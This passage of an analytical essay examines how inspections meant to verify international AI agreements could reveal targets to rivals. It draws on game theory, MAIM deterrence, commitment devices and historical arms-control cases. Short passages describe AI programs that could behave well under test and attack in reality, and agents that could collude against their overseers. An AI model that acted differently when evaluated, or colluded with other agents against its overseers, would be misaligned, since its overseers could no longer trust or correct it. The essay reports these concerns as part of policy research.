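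The proof relies on periods being so short that B is unlikely to finish arming before A can react. In the example, if the chance of success per period were 40 per cent instead of 30, B could expect to gain 2.06 by cheating and to lose at most 1.8, so even perfect detection would not deter it. This happens once the chance exceeds about 35 per cent.

This matters for AI because a forbidden project might advance a long way between inspections. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on tamper-resistant devices that monitor AI chips, suggests that the first state to break an agreement might have only about an even chance of winning the race that follows if the other side detects the violation quickly. Its chance could be much higher if detection is slow.

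### Secrets kept at the same site

How severe the trade-off is depends on how intrusive the inspections must be and on what else the inspectors would see. Coe and Vaynman illustrate the first factor with two possible bans. The first is on producing nuclear explosive material. Production is slow and takes place in a small number of large reactors and enrichment plants, so inspectors can check the ban at those sites. The second is on making weapons from existing material. B could do this quickly and on a small scale at many military bases, and pass it off as testing conventional explosives, so inspectors would have to search the bases.

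Training the largest AI models resembles producing the material for a weapon, because it has needed big sites that satellites can find. Running a finished model resembles making the weapon itself, since a few easily hidden servers may be enough. A limit on giant training sites therefore requires much less intrusive inspection than a ban on using a particular model. But training may not stay so easy to watch. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a state could spread a forbidden training run over many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each.

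*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests inspecting only the largest clusters. Inspectors might check only a random sample of chips or racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with remote monitoring equipment. Such a visit would reveal little to an attacker, but it would also miss a training run spread across smaller sites.

Inspections must also be more intrusive if the forbidden activity looks like a permitted one or if B can switch between them quickly. A data centre's operator can stop serving customers and start training a model without any change visible to a satellite. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied how easily observers could tell the military and civilian uses of 24 military technologies apart, and how widely armies and the civilian economy used each one. They call the group that was both hard to distinguish and widely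 used a "dead zone", because arms control failed for almost every technology in it, including drones and cyber weapons.

A commercial cloud data centre also seems hard to inspect without exposing military secrets. Its chips can do civilian or military work, and one building may serve banks, hospitals and an army. Civilian and military nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology has few uses, so inspectors at an enrichment plant learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces. A campus that only trains models would be closer to the nuclear case, and a better candidate for inspection.

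How much monitoring A needs also depends on how much B could gain by cheating. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance less. Similarly, a cap on training runs that left both rivals with strong models would need less monitoring than a complete ban if a slightly larger run brought only a slight advantage. If a slightly larger run brought a decisive advantage, A would need to be almost certain of detecting it.

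The second factor, probably the more serious one for data centres, is what else B keeps at the site. An inspector checking a training run may be close to the weights, the developer's training methods, customers' data, military work and the only backup. Even simple checks can reveal target information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes cameras to show that nobody has removed or altered the chips, and checks for hidden rooms where a state could keep undeclared chips. But the cameras would also show which hall the chips are in, and inspectors would need a good floor plan to rule out hidden rooms.

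Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer where private firms own the sites and play no part in national security, and where a free press has already made much public. Many data centres belong to private firms, but those firms may also do military work, as Iran said Amazon does. A rival would also learn less from an inspection in the United States, where journalists report on data centres and companies advertise them, than from one in China, where more is kept secret.

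An operator that expected inspectors could move some of these secrets, such as its backups and military work, to other buildings, which would ease the trade-off without any new inspection technology. An AI system acting on its own behalf is less able to do this, because the compute that an inspector would examine for forbidden training may be the same compute that the system runs on and fights with.

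### Where the model's assumptions matter

In the main model only B can arm, whereas AI rivals would probably both be developing new systems. The appendix extends the model to two sides that can both arm and monitor each other, and the main results still hold. No deal exists if the trade-off is too severe for either side, so offering equal access does not solve the problem. Each side does best in a conflict if its rival is open and it is closed, so a side that meant to attack would expel the other's inspectors first. The rival might then take any expulsion as a sign of attack, even if the real cause was a dispute over access.

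The model also assumes that B can cancel A's advantage by closing again, which may make openness look safer than it is. The assumption is reasonable for information that soon goes out of date, such as which servers are running today, but a floor plan stays useful long after inspections end. B can move its backups once an agreement fails, but it can't quickly move a large data centre.

Coe and Vaynman also assume that the only uncertainty is whether B is investing, so both sides know how much A would gain from an attack. Real rivals would have to guess. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI capability is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that existing measurements are often wrong. They add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. If B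 cannot tell how much A would gain from an inspection, it may refuse one that would have been safe or accept one that isn't.

The model also doesn't allow for false alarms, since A never sees evidence of cheating when B has complied. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example that American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was preparing a nationwide cloud service. If A punishes every suspicious sign, it will sometimes start a conflict with a rival that kept its word, but waiting for better evidence makes cheating safer for B.

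Finally, no outsider in the model punishes A for abusing what it learns. In the example, if monitoring raised A's value from attacking to 7, an outside penalty worth 0.7 would lower it to 6.3, just inside the limit. But allies or an international agency would have to impose the penalty after a successful first strike, when A might be the only remaining power with advanced AI. An agency could instead keep the inspectors' reports from A, but that protects B only if no inspector works for A.

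### Whether AI systems could bind themselves

B needs only a binding promise that A will not benefit from what the inspections reveal, which is narrower than a promise never to fight. If A could make such a promise, Corollary 2 would apply and a deal would always exist, at least where A could react quickly to cheating.

Rendall and colleagues raise the possibility that advanced AI could help countries make binding commitments, but note that it would also create opportunities for coercion. The same ability would let a government bind itself to carrying out a threat. Scher and Thiergart consider a more specific method, designing AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements. In 2024 they thought a few years of research would probably make this feasible for the systems of the time, but that it might be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

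Such a system could restrict only its own behavior, so if an AI planner refused to use an inspector's report for targeting, an officer could still copy the addresses into another computer. The method would be more useful where AI systems already did most of the military planning, or where the rivals were AI systems with no human commanders to overrule them.

B would also need to know that the commitment was real. A could let B examine the system's code, but that might expose a flaw for B to attack, so trying to solve step 4 would recreate the problem in step 2. B would also have to rule out a second, unrestricted system kept elsewhere. Clifton's idea of a jointly built successor avoids some of these problems, because both sides would know how it worked. Another possibility is agents that disclose information only if the other side is bound (see "When proving strength also reveals a weak point").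 These arguments are about future systems, so rivals deciding today whether to admit inspectors could not rely on them.

### The case for leaving data centres exposed

Exposure is a danger to the side that discloses, but some strategists think it could also keep the peace. In mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the standoff that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe, the threat of sabotage discourages rivals from bidding for dominance, but only while their AI projects remain open to attack.

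Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, recommend keeping rival projects "visible and vulnerable to each other". They say states should agree on a ladder of responses that starts with minor sabotage, discuss which activities would provoke an attack, and avoid hardening their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. They also propose inspections and building data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. A state would have most reason to attack a project that used many AI systems to design their own successors without human help.

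Critics doubt that states could learn enough about their rivals' AI projects. AI Frontiers points out that chips and data centres are an incomplete guide to progress, since a new algorithm may matter as much, and that spying to monitor a project is hard to distinguish from spying to copy it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies a circular problem in the proposal, which is that states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states can begin with espionage and add inspections later, and that a threat can deter without an exact trigger. The second point is convincing for deterrence in general, but a vague trigger makes false alarms more dangerous.

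MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a determined rival, which could restart a corrupted training run from an earlier saved version. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, covert sabotage slowed the American and Chinese projects without stopping either. Yandex's account of its supercomputers, if true, fits this view. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that delay is still useful, because an aggressive state would have to spend money on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

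The threat may also not be credible between nuclear powers. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over apparently harmless research by a nuclear-armed rival. But they think a government might take the risk if it could see that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

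Mazarr's main objection is that MAIM inverts the logic of nuclear deterrence. Deterrence held during the Cold War because neither side could disarm the other, whereas MAIM depends on each side being ready to attack first. In an earlier essay, he and two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also rejects the comparison with mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption but say critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of retaliation. They attribute the danger of early attacks to the race for superintelligence, which would exist whether or not anyone adopted their proposal.

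They may be right that the race would create that danger anyway, but their reply does not show that making the targets easier to hit would reduce it. AI Frontiers warns of essentially the same reciprocal fear that Schelling described, with data centres in place of bombers.

Mazarr instead proposes dispersing, concealing and hardening AI systems. Both governments would promise not to attack each other's progress, but would gather as much intelligence about it as they could. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so he sees no single moment that would justify a war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the American AI industry more resilient, along with defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons.

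Hardening has its own risks. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a secretive, heavily protected race would cause panic. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence over racing, describes a particularly dangerous situation in which projects become resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, so that a missile strike is the only remaining threat. This could happen if a project had good computer security but its building was not protected against attack.

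### When exposure restrains and when it tempts

Both camps can be right, because an attack can stop a bid for dominance without disarming the victim. Whether it also disarms the victim depends on what the victim has outside its data centres.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for a nuclear standoff that makes the difference clear. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the rival, D the damage that retaliation would cause, and I the fixed cost of attacking. A first strike pays only if the prize is worth at least

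(I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π.

If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must be worth at least 102 for an attack to be worthwhile when the chance of success, π, is 50 per cent, about 12 when it is 90 per cent, and about 2 when it is 99 per cent. Information about targets makes an attack more attractive by raising π.

For a state with nuclear submarines, revealing the location of a data centre hardly changes π. Exposure can then restrain the state from bidding for dominance, and it does not invite a disarming strike. It may still invite smaller attacks, especially covert ones, if the attacker expects the victim not to risk nuclear war over a data centre. Wildeford thinks a state that fell behind in AI could probably protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep a second-strike capability. If so, exposing its data centres would still not invite a disarming strike.

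If an AI system can retaliate only with its own compute and copies, the same address may change π a great deal, and exposure mostly increases the rival's temptation to strike first. States could move towards this position if their armed forces came to depend on AI for command or cyber defence. A data centre that was once only a valuable project would then be part of their means of retaliation.

A rival is also more tempted to attack an exposed project when the exposure is about to end. If a state announces that it will move its training underground in two years, a rival that relies on being able to sabotage that training has two years to act. Hardening a project is safer if it happens before the project looks threatening, or if both sides do it together.

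A rival could also expose its large training sites while hiding a few backup copies of its current AI system, along with enough chips to run them. Others could still disrupt an attempt to train a much stronger system, but they couldn't count on destroying the current one. This would meet the main demand of MAIM's advocates and part of Mazarr's. The hidden reserve would deter an attack only if it could do serious harm, and others would need some assurance that it was small.

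## When proving strength also reveals a weak point

Step 2 of the argument is that useful disclosures also reveal information about targets. Coe and Vaynman's bargaining model takes this as given and varies how severe the problem is. An older branch of game theory examines whether rivals would disclose anything in the first place. Its best-known result is that rivals who can prove how strong they are should do so without any treaty, but this can fail if the proof also reveals something the other side could attack.

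### Why silence usually gives the weak away

Suppose an AI developer owns 20,000, 40,000, 60,000, 80,000 or 100,000 chips, and its rival thinks each total is equally likely. The developer can prove its total or keep quiet, but it cannot fake a proof. It wants to look strong because that will get it better terms.

If every developer kept quiet, the rival would assume the average, 60,000 chips. A developer with 80,000 or 100,000 would do better by proving it. Once the rival expects this, it assumes a silent developer has one of the three lower totals, which average 40,000, so a developer with 60,000 also does better by proving its total. The average for the silent then drops to 30,000, and the developer with 40,000 prefers to prove its total too. Only the developer with 20,000 stays quiet, so the rival can infer its total from its silence.

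Economists call this *unraveling*. DiGiovanni and Clifton trace it to work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981. If unraveling worked between AI rivals, a reliable way to check claims would be enough to remove the misjudgements in step 1.

Silence doesn't always reveal weakness. If the rival is unsure whether the developer can prove anything, silence may have an innocent explanation. If proof is expensive, a developer that would gain only a little from it won't bother. People may also misread silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple experiment in which players disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, which a government facing a silent rival in a crisis would have little chance to get.

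In those cases the strongest rivals usually still want to be seen, if they can prove their strength at a reasonable price. The more dangerous failure is one where the strong stay quiet too, because the other side would use what it learned against them. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies games of this sort, in which the side with the secret does not want everything known. It finds that being able to disclose evidence can even leave that side worse off, in some equilibria, than having no evidence to disclose. (An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by departing alone.)

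### A country with one weak point

DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate the problem with an example in which two countries dispute a territory. They analyze it most fully in an earlier version of their paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022). Country 1 proposes a split, and country 2 accepts it or goes to war. Country 2's army may be weak or strong, and country 1 doesn't know which. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, which country 1 considers equally likely. Country 1 can make a sneak attack on either place, whether or not there is a war. An inspection that shows the army's strength also shows where the weak point is.

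The paper uses algebra, but numbers make the logic easier to follow. Let the territory be worth 1 and let war cost each side 0.1. A weak army wins 30 per cent of the time and a strong one 70 per cent, and country 1 thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the army is strong. War is then worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to a weak country 2 and 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to a strong one. Country 1 has two sensible offers:

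- If it offers 0.6, country 2 accepts whatever its strength, and country 1 keeps 0.4.
- If it offers 0.2, a weak country accepts and country 1 keeps 0.8. A strong country fights, which leaves country 1 with 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The average is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65.

Country 1 therefore makes the low offer, and war follows whenever the army is strong. It would make this offer as long as it believed the chance of a strong army was below two-thirds.

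If there were no weak point, an inspection would prevent the war. Country 1 would offer 0.6 to a country that had proved its strength and keep 0.4, twice what it gets by fighting.

Once the model includes the weak point, country 1 gains 0.1 from a sneak attack on the right place and loses 0.3 from one on the wrong place. A blind guess has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.1, so country 1 attacks neither. After an inspection reveals the weak point, it can gain 0.1 for certain, so it attacks.

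Suppose the attack lowers country 2's payoff by 0.2. A strong country that admits inspectors ends up with 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, while one that refuses and fights gets 0.6, so it refuses. It would refuse even if country 1 split the gains from peace equally and offered 0.7, since 0.7 − 0.2 is only 0.5. A weak country refuses as well. Country 1 therefore can't infer strength from a refusal and keeps offering 0.2, and the strong country fights a war that passing an inspection could have prevented.

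Country 1 might offer 0.85 in return for access. That would more than cover the damage from the sneak attack, and country 1 would still get 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.25, which is more than it would get in a war. But once the inspectors have reported, a strong country will accept 0.6, so country 1 no longer has any reason to give 0.85. Without a binding promise, country 2 cannot rely on the higher offer.

Secrecy about the location of a weak point is harder to unravel than secrecy about strength. Every army would like to pass for a strong one, so the pretence runs in one direction. But a country with its weak point in the north wants to pass for one with its weak point in the south, and vice versa, so the pretence runs in a circle. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a proof that full unraveling is certain when no such circle exists. The proof therefore does not guarantee full unraveling when the location is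 hidden.

If country 2 could prove its strength without revealing its weak point, the two countries could again avoid the war, and neither would need to make a binding commitment. Some designs aim for this by having inspectors report only a verdict (see "Showing intentions without showing targets").

Separating the two facts is not always enough. In another of DiGiovanni and Clifton's examples, a village's warriors are camped on a mountain, and the higher the camp, the tougher the warriors. The attackers want to drop paratroopers as close to the camp as possible, but the village wants them to land high up, far from its houses. The village can disclose as much or as little as it likes. Villages with low camps still keep quiet, because an attacker who has to guess will aim higher up the slope. With the paper's numbers, about 62 per cent of possible camps stay hidden, and all of those villages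 end up fighting. Strength and location are linked in a similar way for a rival whose power comes from one enormous data centre, since very few sites could account for that power.

### How much an inspection can leak

An inspection does not have to be leak-free. If country 1's confidence that it has the right place is p, an attack that gains g when right and costs c when wrong has an expected value of pg − (1 − p)c. That is above zero only if

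p > c ÷ (g + c).

In the example, this threshold is 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 75 per cent. Suppose the inspectors establish the army's strength beyond doubt but guess the weak point correctly only 70 per cent of the time. Country 1 then knows enough to offer 0.6, but it doesn't attack because 70 per cent is below the threshold, so there is neither a war nor a raid.

The limit applies to Country 1's confidence after each report the inspectors might bring back, not just to the average. Suppose the inspectors have a 40 per cent chance of seeing the weak point and otherwise learn nothing about it. Country 1's confidence will average 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70 per cent, which looks safe, but 40 per cent of the time Country 1 will be certain and will attack.

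Leaks also add up. If two independent reports are each right 70 per cent of the time and both name the same place, country 1's confidence rises to 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or 84 per cent. The reports will agree in 58 per cent of cases. Two such reports are safe together only if each is right no more than about 63 per cent of the time. A country that approves each inspection separately could therefore reveal its weak point even if every inspection is safe on its own.

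With more hiding places, the attacker starts further below the 75 per cent threshold, which does not change. Confidence of 75 per cent means odds of 3 to 1. With n equally likely places, the odds on any one start at 1 to n − 1, so the evidence must favour that place over the others by a factor of more than 3(n − 1).

| Possible places | Confidence before inspection | How strongly the evidence must favour one place |
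|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | More than 3 to 1 |
| 10 | 10% | More than 27 to 1 |
| 100 | 1% | More than 297 to 1 |

Inspectors might instead clear places one by one. With m places left, confidence in each is 1/m, so in the example country 1 attacks only when a single place remains. It would attack sooner if the gain were larger. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 0.1 if the strike missed, the threshold is 9 per cent, and it attacks once ten places are left. An attacker that can strike many places at once is also harder to deter. Suppose country 1 could hit 20 places, and a strike on the right place was certain to work. With the example's original payoffs, including a loss of 0.3 if every strike missed, it would attack once 26 or fewer places remained.

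The threshold can also drop after the disclosure. If a crisis doubled the gain from a successful attack to 0.2, the threshold would fall to 60 per cent, and a 70 per cent report that was harmless when it was disclosed would justify an attack. Country 2 needs a margin of safety to allow for such changes and for its own errors in estimating country 1's gain.

The example is too optimistic about first strikes because it assumes that the sneak attack leaves the odds of winning the war unchanged, whereas a counterforce strike is meant to change them. Suppose an attack on the weak point, made before the bargaining, cut a strong army's chance of winning from 70 to 50 per cent. Country 1 could then offer 0.4 instead of 0.6, which would raise its gain from the attack to 0.3 and lower the threshold to 50 per cent, so that even a blind guess would break even. Fear of retaliation raises the threshold.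 In the earlier example of five copies, the attacker needed to be 99 per cent sure because it stood to lose a hundred times what it could gain. A rival that can still retaliate after losing its weak point can therefore accept much leakier inspections than one that cannot.

### Disclosing only to a rival that is already bound

DiGiovanni and Clifton's own remedy changes who sees the result of the inspection, but not the inspection itself. Each side hands its decisions to a *commitment device*, which could be a computer program, and each device can read the other before acting. Country 2's device admits the inspectors only if country 1's device is bound to make a fair offer and not exploit the weak point.

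The idea goes back to a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Tennenholtz had the players submit programs that could read each other's code. A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself makes cooperation stable, because it betrays anyone who submits a different program. *A Commitment Folk Theorem*, by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, extended this to all two-player games without secrets. In game theory, a *folk theorem* is a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable.

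Secrets add a difficulty, because players may lie about them. If country 1 promised 0.7 to a strong country, a weak one would claim to be strong. In *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013), Forges therefore had to restrict the result to deals that give nobody a reason to lie. DiGiovanni and Clifton let the devices disclose secrets in a form that nobody can fake, which removes the restriction. According to their theorem, an outcome can be an equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

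- Some joint plan of action, which may include a shared coin toss, would produce it.
- Every player, whatever its secret, expects at least as much as it could get if the others punished it as hard as they could while hiding their own secrets from it.

An efficient outcome, in which no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off, can therefore be achieved if it meets the second condition. In equilibrium, each device discloses its owner's secret and plays its part in the plan if it finds the right devices on the other side. Otherwise, it withholds the secret and punishes.

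For a strong country 2, the possible results are as follows.

| What happens | Country 1 gets | Strong country 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection, then war | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Inspection with no binding promise, then a raid | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Inspection after country 1 is bound to offer 0.7 and not to raid | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Country 1 would most like an inspection it could exploit, but country 2 would never allow one. Of the two outcomes country 1 can get, the one with a binding promise is better for both countries. Country 1 can still offer 0.2 to a country that doesn't prove its strength, so it loses nothing against weak opponents.

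Devices that recognise only exact copies are fragile, since a rival with the same intentions but slightly different code would be treated as an enemy. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also designed a program that simulates the other program and cooperates if that one does. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each uses shared random numbers to cooperate unconditionally with a small probability, which eventually ends the chain of simulations.

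This makes the program slightly exploitable. If the probability is 1 per cent, a cheat can gain at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game. Lowering the probability reduces the risk but lengthens the simulation. The chain is only sure to stop after two lucky draws in a row, which at 1 per cent takes roughly 10,000 rounds on average. The guarantee limits only the cheat's gain, and the victim may lose more. For example, country 2 suffers 0.2 of damage from a raid that is worth 0.1 to country 1.

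Instead of simulating its opponent, a program can try to prove how the opponent will behave. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses a program that betrays its opponent unless it can find a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate. Two copies of it cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, and no opponent can exploit it. But these programs are only a few lines long and play a game without secrets. Proving how a model with a trillion parameters will behave is far harder. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) takes a more practical approach and uses language models to interpret the other side's code approximately. This may be good enough for everyday cooperation, but one mistake could reveal a weak point to a rival that was never bound to cooperate.

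### What the programs would have to guarantee

The theorem assumes that the code each player shows is the code that acts. Duclaux and colleagues show that if each player can swap its program for one that behaves differently but looks the same to the other player, the programs achieve nothing, and the only stable outcomes (leaving aside randomised strategies) are those of the ordinary game. Their result covers games without secrets, but the same reasoning applies to the two countries. If country 2 cannot tell a bound program from an unbound imitation, it again refuses the inspection and fights.

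Testing the other program helps only if that program cannot recognise a test. A program that knew it was in a simulation could cooperate there and attack in reality. Duclaux and colleagues connect this problem to the concern that AI systems can sometimes tell when someone is evaluating them. DiGiovanni and Clifton guard against it by ensuring that no program can see how deep in the chain of simulations it is.

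Reading an AI system's code is more reliable than testing it, but the system's weights might reveal where its backups are as well as whether it is bound. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating the part that makes decisions from the part that stores private information, so that a system can expose the first without the second. They also suggest a sealed box in which copies of the two systems examine each other completely and report only what their devices decide. If a copy tries to send out anything the other side's device has refused to disclose, the box deletes everything inside it. Both sides would have to trust the box, and each would need evidence that the copy inside matched the system outside.

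Punishment also has to deter players from breaking the plan. In the theorem, a player that breaks the plan faces opponents who have kept their secrets from it. If the player learns the secret before breaking the plan, those opponents are weaker than the theorem assumes. For example, country 2's threat to fight deters country 1 less once country 1 has destroyed the weak point. The commitment therefore has to bind the players before the disclosure, without relying on later threats.

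DiGiovanni and Clifton offer the theorem as an ideal to work towards. Duclaux and colleagues warn that doing so carries a risk, because agents that can verify and bind each other could also collude against the people overseeing them. In their experiments, greater transparency between the agents led to more cooperation, which represented collusion in that setting.

### If the recipient changes after learning the secret

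The game ends when the two countries settle, but country 1 still has the location of the weak point in its files. Someone could copy those files or replace the program that was bound to ignore them. The replacement could be a new version of the model, or a different system chosen by a new government.

One solution is to make the recipient forget. *Conditional Recall* describes hypothetical generals who tour each other's bases, examine all the weapons, agree on who would win, and then forget the visit. People cannot do this, but software might if it ran in a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read. The chip can issue an *attestation*, a signed statement of which program it is running, so each side could check before disclosing anything that the program would delete the information it received.

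*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) works out a version of this for inventors, who have to describe an idea to sell it but may then have it stolen. AI agents for the inventor and the investor negotiate inside the sealed hardware, which deletes everything if they fail to agree. The hardware isn't perfectly secure, so this is safe only for secrets below a certain value. That limit depends on how many hardware suppliers would have to conspire to extract the secret, how likely they are to be caught and how large the penalty would be. The location of a rival's last backup could be worth far more than an invention, and a government that used it to win a war might never face the penalty.

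AI agents would also have to judge correctly when such an environment is safe. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) gave ten language models an invention to sell and varied the evidence that the conversation was secure. Another model scored each one's disclosure from 0 to 1.

| Evidence given to the model | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| A statement that the environment is not secure | 0.303 |
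| An unverified statement that it is secure | 0.445 |
| The same statement and a passed attestation | 0.468 |
| The same statement and a failed attestation | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed less when the attestation failed, so they recognised a warning. But an unsupported claim of security had much more effect on average than proof did, and three models disclosed less after seeing the proof. A rival could exploit the models' response to unsupported claims by lying about its security. The attestations were simulated, and the models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better. In an earlier trial by Bottazzi and Park, models playing the board game Diplomacy formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate in protected conditions, although the protection should have made it safer to share plans.

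A commitment that might fail can still be worth accepting. In the example, a binding deal raises a strong country 2's share from 0.6 to 0.7, a gain of 0.1, but country 2 loses 0.2 if country 1 breaks free and attacks. The deal is worthwhile as long as the chance of such an attack is below 50 per cent. If country 2 would lose its entire share of 0.7 in the attack, the chance must be below 0.1 ÷ 0.7, or about 14 per cent. With a 5 per cent chance each year that someone replaces or modifies the recipient and then attacks, the total risk reaches that level in about three years.

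How long the secret stays useful therefore matters as much as how firmly the recipient is bound. Country 2 could safely disclose a weak point that it will repair next month to a program it trusts for a year. But a data centre's layout may stay the same for a decade, and over that time the same 5 per cent annual risk becomes a 40 per cent chance of failure. If the inspectors are people, nobody can delete what they remember.

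## What happened when rivals were asked to open their sites

If inspections reveal targets, and a rival cannot promise to ignore what it learns, states should refuse inspectors where an attack could do the most harm and admit them where it could do little. Coe and Vaynman looked for this pattern in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. By their count, the arms races in those three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

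### Iraq and the inspectors, 1991–2003

After the 1991 war, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that Iraq complied, alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Iraq had to open its weapons sites, its records and its staff to inspectors from many countries, including the United States, which was also trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

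Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspections. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam was protecting himself. His palaces were big enough to hide a weapons programme, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing weapons and guarding him, so inspectors who questioned its staff would learn how he was protected. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved places like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

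Iraq had reason to worry about inspections. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. But senior American officials mostly took Iraq's refusals as proof that it was hiding weapons.

The most likely case of inspection findings being used in an attack is from December 1998. UNSCOM's chairman reported that Iraq was not cooperating, the inspectors left, and American and British aircraft and missiles struck Iraq for four days. The military analyst William Arkin examined the target list in The Washington Post the following month. Only 13 of about 100 targets were related to chemical or biological weapons or missiles, while about half were part of the regime itself, including palaces, secret police and guard units. Arkin thought UNSCOM had given American planners much of what they knew about these regime targets. American newspapers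 also reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work as cover to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces.

Strong evidence shows that the inspections gave American intelligence access to Iraq. The evidence that Washington used a particular finding to target a particular bomb is circumstantial, because it also had satellites, defectors and its own intercepts. Iraq kept inspectors out for the next four years.

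Coe and Vaynman go further and make the doubtful claim that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. Inspections reassure a government only if it believes the inspectors. Iraq admitted a new inspection team in November 2002 and let it into palaces. In March 2003 the IAEA's head confirmed that the agency had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and the United States invaded anyway. *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, says the agency had lost credibility in Washington partly because it had missed much of Iraq's earlier nuclear work.

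### Britain and France between the wars

In the 1920s and early 1930s the great powers discussed limits on their armies and air forces. Spies could not have checked such limits, because an aircraft factory could switch from airliners to bombers and conscription could quickly turn civilians into soldiers. France insisted on inspections because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany would remain weaker. Britain and France believed inspections could work, since the Allies had already imposed them on Germany after the First World War.

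Britain resisted because inspectors would see how little it had. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Ministers were especially worried about what France would learn, because Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty to help defend it against a German attack, and an inspection would have shown that the promise was worth little. American officials had a more ordinary fear, that Japan would learn too much target information about the defences of the Philippines.

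The great powers reached no agreement on armies or air forces, so nobody found out how they would have used the information. The British case suggests that disclosing only totals can be dangerous, even though it reveals no locations. Britain was keeping the total itself secret, and publishing it might have encouraged an attack.

Limits on large warships were easier to monitor. The naval treaties signed in Washington and London did not provide for inspections, because a battleship took years to build and usually stood in the open during construction. The Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of any new battleship. Small breaches of the tonnage limits might go unnoticed, but the Admiralty judged that they would hardly matter. The treaties restrained spending on large warships for more than a decade, while other kinds of arming continued.

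### Soviet and American objections to inspection

By 1951, American intelligence analysts were describing the trade-off in much the way Coe and Vaynman do. In a CIA estimate that year, they found that two aims of any inspection scheme, keeping American secrets and forcing Soviet disclosure, were largely contradictory. They also compared what each side would learn from things inspectors noticed in passing, such as how well troops were trained and maintained their equipment. They judged that the United States would learn more about general conditions, because the Soviet Union was so closed, while the Soviet Union would learn more about atomic research.

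A secret paper prepared for the US arms control agency in 1963 comes closest to the argument about first strikes. According to Coe and Vaynman, who found it in the archives, it named military vulnerability as the main Soviet objection to inspectors, because access to Soviet territory "might yield additional target information" and so improve an American counterforce strike. It also cited Soviet leaders' dislike of any authority on their soil that they did not control. The paper is an American reading of Soviet motives, and few internal Soviet records are available to check it against.

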